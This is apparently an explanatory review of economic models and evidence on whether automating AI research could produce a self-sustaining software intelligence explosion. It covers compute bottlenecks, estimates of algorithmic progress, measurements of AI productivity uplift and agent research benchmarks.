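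His argument also makes r less useful for forecasting. Whether growth explodes depends on returns at all the levels of A still to be reached. An r above 1 today is evidence for a later explosion, but low returns at higher levels of A could prevent it, and an r below 1 today could rise.

### Easy gains running out

A single number for the level of software can't distinguish easy improvements from hard ones. Tom Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People are slower but can reach everything. In symbols that don't clash with those of the growth equation,

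share of apples left = h·e^(−H−M) + (1 − h)·e^(−H),

where h is the share of apples within the robots' reach. H and M are the amounts of human and machine searching, each scaled by how quickly it finds apples.

Suppose that h is 0.3 and that people have already done one unit of searching, which leaves 37% of the apples. Unlimited robots then clear everything they can reach and leave 26%. People would have had to do about a third more work to get the same gain. Running more robots adds nothing, and people still remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of work. Progress jumps and then returns to its old rate, whereas in the full-automation equation a larger AI workforce always speeds it up.

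Cunningham and Shetty point to a public contest to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two improvements from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a similar problem. It tried about 700 changes and kept around 20 that together made training about 11% more efficient. He called the gains real but not yet ground-breaking. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate from the evidence that agents in March 2026 could improve such programs by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Newer systems can probably achieve more.

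That is also the main reply to the model. Each generation of AI can pick apples that the previous one couldn't, and a human discovery may put new ones within reach. If companies release new AI systems often enough, the separate jumps could merge into smooth and rapid progress. The model also leaves out the fact that agents help people work faster. The remaining apples may be easier to reach in some areas than in others. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around an AI model, where ideas are easy to test, and less well at pre-training (the main, initial training), where it takes a long time to learn whether an idea works at scale.

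For the loop to sustain itself, each generation of agents has to improve the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Cunningham and Shetty express this with the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Doubling the agents' time horizon has to let them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. This condition plays the same role as an r above 1, but past values of r came from human researchers, who could work on the whole tree. Until agents can also do that, those values may overstate how far AI research can go without people.

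## Experiments and price data on whether compute limits research

AI agents that could do everything a human researcher does would still need chips to test their ideas. If a company with a fixed stock of chips gained a million AI researchers, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. Or they might need fewer experiments, because they would choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Which is more likely depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experimental compute.

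### What σ implies

Suppose that a company spends half its research budget on labour, L, and half on experimental compute, E. Benjamin Jones's formula for combining research tasks can also combine these two inputs:

R = (½·L^θ + ½·E^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
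|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 6.0× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 10× | 32× | 270× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 32× | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute sets a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

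A ceiling still affects whether the software loop can sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, r for all inputs has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, as Ho and Whitfill assumed when they divided their estimates by three, r for labour alone has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

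These conditions describe the long run. With σ = 2 and an r of 1.2, r for labour alone starts at 0.6, because labour is half the budget. As labour becomes abundant, compute matters less, and r for labour alone reaches 1 once labour grows 25-fold. Progress in the closed loop would therefore slow at first and accelerate later, unless automation immediately increased labour 25-fold.

### Wages and compute prices at four companies

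Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way AI companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money buys more compute per researcher:

compute per researcher ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ.

Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. With σ = 0.5, the company would buy about 3 times as much compute per researcher, so it would spend a smaller share of its budget on compute. With σ = 2, it would buy 100 times as much, and compute's share would rise. In this model, a compute share that rises while compute gets cheaper is a sign that σ is above 1.

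The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the earliest from 2014. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wage estimates came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute was based on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for performance.

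The study had almost no data on research compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 research compute at a third of its training compute, so the study assumed the same ratio for every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed.

In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. In a second model, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, so experiments have to grow as frontier models grow. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The table shows how both estimates changed with the data and method, with standard errors in brackets.

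| Data or method | σ, with raw compute as the input | σ, with frontier-sized experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. That is fair for the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the middle column is below 1, while the corresponding main estimate is above 1. Calculating compute prices differently was enough to change the result from easy substitutes to something close to the borderline case.

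The two models give different results because they use different prices: one uses the price of a unit of compute, and the other uses the cost of an experiment near the size of a frontier training run. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies shifted their budgets toward it, which suggests that compute easily substitutes for labor. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the frontier model, companies were therefore spending a growing share of their budgets on an input that was getting more expensive, as we would expect if labor couldn't easily replace it.

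The data can't settle which model is right. The four companies were all scaling up at the same time, and the growth of training compute explains much of the variation. Companies may also have bought more compute because it had become more useful, rather than because it was cheaper. The correction in the last row of the table is meant to address this by using only the wage differences that come from local labour markets, but it still relies on the same few companies and years. Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline model has better data. But if that model were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed drastically.

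The frontier model also has a serious problem, because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. If σ were zero and the number of experiments had stayed constant, most of the companies' hiring would have been a waste of money.

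A reader of Davidson's post also objected to a low σ, arguing that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now, and neither has. Davidson replied that this was convincing enough for him to favour a σ above 0.83 in the simple model, but weaker against the version with frontier-sized experiments.

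How much compute limits research therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Low-compute experiments may reveal little about the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and further research might improve their methods. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, the company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed gain like this raises the limit on research but doesn't remove it. For the limit to keep rising, AI researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments.

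Better algorithms don't help in the frontier model, even though they reduce the compute each experiment needs. They make the frontier training run more efficient to the same degree, so the company's experiments stay the same size relative to the AI model it is trying to improve.

### Which inventions made training more efficient

Experiments on past inventions offer some evidence about small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy.

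The experiments started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. These components included how the network represents word order, the function each artificial neuron applies, and the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped. All the improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

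Gundlach and colleagues added generous estimates from other studies for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested, but could still explain only about a 76-fold gain in small models, far less than 22,000-fold.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. To reach a fairly low accuracy, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. To reach a higher accuracy, which takes more compute, it needed a twenty-ninth. Extending the two curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gave an efficiency gain of about 77-fold. Removing four later refinements from the Transformer made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size, so their advantage didn't grow with scale.

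A change in how developers used their compute also mattered more at large scale. The Kaplan scaling guidelines of 2020 recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. The Chinchilla guidelines of 2022 corrected this by recommending that model size and training data increase in equal proportion. The two recommendations are similar for small runs but diverge as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues derived the benefit mathematically, assuming that developers had followed the Kaplan guidelines, though it is unclear whether they did for many models.

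Their estimates for a large training run in 2023, compared with an LSTM using the same compute, are:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers trained under the older guidelines | 352× | Yes |
| From the older guidelines to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other improvements included in the total | 2.6× | No |
| Total | 3,360× | |

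The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured in doublings. At a much smaller scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law. Based on the two totals, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the efficiency gain by about 2.3.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 352-fold gain comes from extending a modest difference between two curves to training runs thousands of times larger. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs, but earlier studies of other designs found little such effect. Gundlach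 and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and covered nothing after 2023, so they say little about the reasoning models and post-training methods behind much recent progress.

If the most valuable inventions look unremarkable in small experiments, researchers with limited compute may miss them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises related work from XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. According to that summary, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to discover and validate. This finding supports the model with frontier-sized experiments, although we can't tell from past inventions what much better researchers would have noticed in small experiments.

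### What happens if compute stops growing

Scale dependence creates a problem for forecasts with fixed compute that would remain even if researchers never ran short of experiments. The usual measure of effective compute assumes

C = A·T,

where T is training compute and C is the capability that results. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

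C = min(A, T)·T.

Here better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves C unchanged. If the company then doubles its compute, T, to 200, C rises fourfold to 40,000, because the larger run can also use twice as much of A.

An analyst who assumed the usual formula would calculate the level of software as C divided by T, getting 100 before the compute increase and 200 after it. They would attribute the doubling to research, although it came entirely from compute.

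Gundlach and colleagues describe a less extreme version of the same mistake. If developers keep training Transformers of one fixed design with more and more compute, efficiency appears to rise about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an earlier version of the Transformer. The apparent gain comes from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM growing with scale, so it would stop if compute stopped growing.

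As a rough illustration, suppose that efficiency triples each year and that growing compute contributes a 63% rise of this kind, or 0.7 of the 1.6 doublings. Without that contribution, the earlier estimate of r for staff and compute together would fall from 0.96 to about 0.53, and r for labour alone would be lower still. The true correction could be smaller, since the 63% rests on extrapolation and applies only to comparisons with an old design. But the correction clearly lowers r, and Chan and colleagues also conclude that scale dependence makes historical estimates of r too high for a future with fixed compute.

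Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would need far more compute than anyone could afford, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to getting more out of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call it directed technical change when incentives influence which technologies people invent. Under this explanation, AI researchers with fixed compute could still make a different kind of rapid progress.

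The slow progress at small scale is some evidence against this. Between 2012 and 2023, many academics had only small computers and good reasons to make the most of them, yet the estimated gain at 10^16 operations was only about 20-fold. But the best-funded laboratories were working on larger models, so the record doesn't show what their researchers could have achieved at small scale.

### How companies divide research compute

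AI companies evidently think experiments are worth a lot of money. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went to work outside final training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

The OpenAI figure is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's data. If final runs took a tenth of the compute, other research used about nine times as much as the final runs, while Whitfill and Wu's data put it at a third as much. The press report they relied on may have counted many trial runs as training. Their results can hold even if the ratio is wrong, but such a large gap shows how poorly outsiders understand this input.

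Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern, with a larger share going to final runs than at OpenAI, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. Three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that the two Chinese companies still have to pay to find out what works, even with copying.

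Newer figures are larger but less detailed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses totaled about $9.7 billion in 2025. Those reports also mention $4.1 billion for training models. None of these figures separate experiments from final training runs. Companies also publish little about how much compute their AI agents use for research.

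A perfect breakdown of one year's spending would show what 1% more compute is worth at the current mix of labour and compute. It wouldn't reveal σ or settle the dispute, which is about what happens when labour grows 100-fold and compute doesn't. Budget shares over several years, along with the prices companies paid, would be more useful. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

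### Tests that could settle the dispute

An experiment could vary labour and compute separately, which never happens in the market. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress they make. They also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. But few organisations have enough compute to run such tests at frontier scale.

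Cunningham and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which a company randomly varies both the labour and the experimental compute each team gets. This would be expensive, so they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

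The answers would reveal σ by allowing a comparison between the speedup from doubling both inputs and the product of the speedups from doubling each alone. The two are equal if σ is 1. The speedup from doubling both is larger than the product if σ is below 1, because each input makes the other more useful, and smaller if σ is above 1.

Managers would need very good judgement, though. With λ = 0.6 and equal budget shares, doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 19% if σ is 0.5 and by 25% if σ is 2, a difference few people could detect by intuition. A tenfold increase would make the difference much clearer, with speedups of 43% and 141%, but few managers have seen their staff grow tenfold while their compute stayed the same. AI labour makes such a comparison easier, because a company can give one team ten times as many agents as another without hiring anyone. However, agents may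 not be a good substitute for skilled researchers, so the answer might apply only to the kind of work agents can already do.

A good experiment would also vary the size of the AI model that each team has to improve. Otherwise it could show that labour replaces compute at one scale, but not whether research needs more compute as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this second question.

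No AI company has published a trial of this kind. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised experiments to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work. Gundlach and colleagues compared small and large models, which covers part of Ho and Whitfill's proposal, but they tested only existing algorithms and used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

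The closest test with AI labour comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a July 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model while the researchers tracked its spending on inference and experiments. It found cheap improvements at first, but its gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Because the agent's curve came from a single run in which spending on inference and experiments rose together, the study can't show whether the agent ran short of compute or ideas.

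## Measurements of how much AI already adds to research

Nobody outside the AI companies can see how much AI adds to research effort, R, so researchers measure things that should rise with it. They time developers at work, ask staff how much AI helps them, count lines of code and give AI agents small research problems. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a 52-fold speedup. AI improved a great deal between those two results, and they also measure very different things. Estimating R from any of them takes several more steps.

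### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had sped them up, overestimating its help by about 40 percentage points.

That trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its result is now mostly out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results of both.

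| Trial | Change in time per task when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates are too low because the study missed many of the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Other developers ran several agents at once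 or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made the hours they logged for each task less reliable.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Measuring the speedup will get harder as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still had to rely on surveys for their estimates of recent uplift.

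### What staff say about their own output

METR (2026) ran the largest of those surveys, questioning 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

The same person can truthfully give both answers. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. With AI, she does those experiments in 25 hours and spends the other 15 building dashboards that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of old-style work in 40 hours, which makes her 3 times as fast. But she never built the dashboards before because they weren't worth 80 hours. If they are worth as much to the project as 16 hours of experiments, the value of her week has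 risen from 40 to 56 hours of experiments, or 1.4-fold. This increase in value is closer to what R is supposed to measure than the increase in speed is.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, according to the company's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

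There are other reasons to suspect that such answers are too high. METR's own employees, who know how wrong the developers' estimates were in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may over-represent enthusiasts.

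Nobody knows how much to correct self-reported speedups. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI reduced the time their tasks took by about 21%, when it actually increased it by 19%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.79, or 1.5. The same error today would reduce Anthropic's reported 4-fold speedup to 2.7-fold and METR's 2-fold speedup to 1.3-fold, though people working with agents may misjudge their speed by a different factor.

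Errors that stay the same size over time distort the trend less than they distort each estimate. METR asked respondents the same question about three dates. The median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5-fold. Those answers imply a 54% rise in the first year and a forecast rise of 25% in the second.

### From merged code to research effort

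Company records don't depend on people's memories, but they measure activity rather than productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

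Even a true 8-fold gain in coding would raise research effort by much less. Suppose that an engineer spends half their time writing code and the rest of their work takes as long as before. The old workload then takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the time, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as productive. With staff at a third of the research budget, the same gain for all staff multiplies R by 1.8^(1/3), or about 1.2. With the illustrative λ of 0.6, software progress would be 1.2^0.6, or about 1.12, times as fast.

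Parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up can also become bottlenecks. Anthropic says that this happened to human code review as engineers submitted more code, and that staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes shouldn't be counted as four years of research, because no company would have spent that much of an engineer's time on them.

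In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Jones's formula for partly automated research gives a rough estimate of how much this could add. If AI had fully taken over 26% of the tasks people do, research effort would be multiplied by at most 1.35 if tasks can't replace one another at all (σ near 0), and by at most 1.8 if σ is 0.5. The actual gain should be smaller because people still supervise the work.

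OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model, reports that the share of the company's research compute running coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, the company's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from a negligible fraction to most of the total. OpenAI adds that these figures don't measure research progress on their own. They do show that the company thinks the agents are worth a rapidly growing share of scarce compute that it could have used for experiments.

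### Agents working alone

Tests of agents on research problems measure output directly, but the problems are much simpler than most research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so the 52-fold result is weak evidence about speedups in real training runs.

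METR chose a problem with much less room for improvement, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is the speed-training contest that Cunningham and Shetty drew on. METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April.

In its July study, METR (2026) defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people below that budget but less above it, because they run out of ideas sooner. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind every record. Both methods suggested roughly 16 hours of work per 1% of speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

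METR then ran six models once each, with budgets of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up in a re-test. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that were tuned too closely to the exact target, and described the agents' changes as mostly fiddling with settings.

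The horizon is very sensitive to the estimate of human costs, as METR shows by varying it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

On the middle estimate, people have put about $250,000 of labour into the contest, so the best agent contributed the equivalent of about 1% of that. METR concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed minimally to progress in this contest. The setup probably understated their cost-effectiveness, since METR gave them constant access to 32 chips and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most bills. But METR judges from the shape of the curves that cheaper experiments wouldn't have increased the final speedup much. The study didn't measure people working with agents, which is how most AI-assisted research happens.

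As training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the human labor needed for each further 1% reduction hardly changed. This would imply a β close to zero, meaning that ideas barely became harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of the hours spent on each record are too rough to be strong evidence.

Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer. Claude Fable 5's best run had reached 3,010 after 24 hours, compared with 3,180 for Opus 4.8's best run (lower is better). On OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 scored 2.65% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69%. But the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%, which suggests that the test is noisy. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of the company's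 systems, which is real work rather than a contest.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

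### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether all this is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They add a step to the software loop, in which better software first produces a more capable model, and the more capable model then adds research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × ε_R × ε_C > 1.

Here r is the returns to research, ε_R is the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of capability, and ε_C is the gain in capability from a proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency. The unit of capability is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

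The estimate sets r to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. It sets ε_C to 6.5, the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling compute does. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

That leaves ε_R, for which they have almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how large it would have to be. If r is 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by ln 2/4.5 = 0.154, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

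Recent productivity gains from AI appear to fall short of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If the gain has since grown from nothing to the 4-fold increase that Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9% (ln(4)/16 = 0.087). Cunningham and colleagues think 4-fold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

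In a separate note, two of the coauthors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

The value of r is uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3× to 10× or more a year. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort grows threefold, r is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and each point has to add only about 7%. The table shows the product of the three terms for different rates of efficiency growth and amounts of uplift. Values above 1 meet the condition.

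| Uplift over the 16 points | Rise in effort per point | Efficiency grows 3× a year (needs 15%) | 6× a year (needs 9.4%) | 10× a year (needs 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 4× for staff, who supply a third of effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Only the entry that combines the highest growth rate with the self-reported 4-fold figure, taken at face value, meets the condition. With the 4-fold figure, efficiency must grow faster than about 7× a year to meet it. With METR's 2-fold figure, no growth rate in this range is high enough.

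The last row includes a correction that Cunningham and colleagues mention but don't calculate. The 4-fold figure measures staff output, and staff are only one input to research. If their output quadruples and experimental compute stays the same, R rises only 4^(1/3), or 1.6-fold, and even tenfold efficiency growth no longer comes close to the threshold. This correction assumes that labour's share stays at a third, and it could be too large if agents also help researchers get more out of each experiment.

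Efficiency growth of 10× a year is also hard to reconcile with an ε_C of 6.5. Ten-fold growth is 3.3 doublings, which should add 15 points a year, or about 20 in the roughly 16 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The actual gain was 16 points, and some of that must have come from extra training compute. If all 16 points came from efficiency, ε_C would be 5.2 and the threshold would be 9%, slightly more than the 4-fold figure gives. Any contribution from compute would raise the threshold further. One pair of models from one company is thin evidence, but it suggests that an analyst can't raise efficiency growth without adjusting the other terms.

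Another mismatch with the same effect is that the 4-fold figure was for Mythos Preview, which is probably a stronger model than Opus 4.8. If it is stronger, the uplift came from more than 16 points, so each point added less than 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate ε_R without asking anyone about uplift. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on inference by a factor for how much one more point of capability is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. Older estimates imply that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI inference to reach the 15% threshold. At 15%, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. If compute is two-thirds of the budget, half the budget means about three-quarters of all research compute. Because the starting share is missing,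 OpenAI's 100-fold rise could have brought inference's share of research compute anywhere between nearly zero and that level.

### Signs of acceleration so far

All of these calculations average over more than a year, and one more point today may have a larger effect than the average. Cunningham and colleagues think it does, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's figures for merged code fit this view: they were flat until 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code, and rose faster in 2026 as it began to work for longer on its own. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points to 76% in the six months to May 2026. If the whole 4-fold uplift had come from the last 9 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 15%, enough to meet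 the condition even with an r of 1.

But evidence that progress itself has sped up has been hard to find. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The same month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's index of its own tests for AI research did rise, from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company's models can score higher on its own tests without its research getting faster.

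Anthropic's finding of no twofold acceleration is what we should expect even if the staff are right about their own output. A 4-fold uplift for staff raises R 1.6-fold, and with a λ of 0.6 that makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. For the pace to double, staff would have to produce 32 times as much, or 8 times as much if λ were 1. The finding is, however, evidence against equating 8 times as much code with 8 times as much research.

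Any acceleration could also be brief, because agents do best where ideas are easy to test. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It would look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration in the data, but it would end unless agents learned to improve the other step too.

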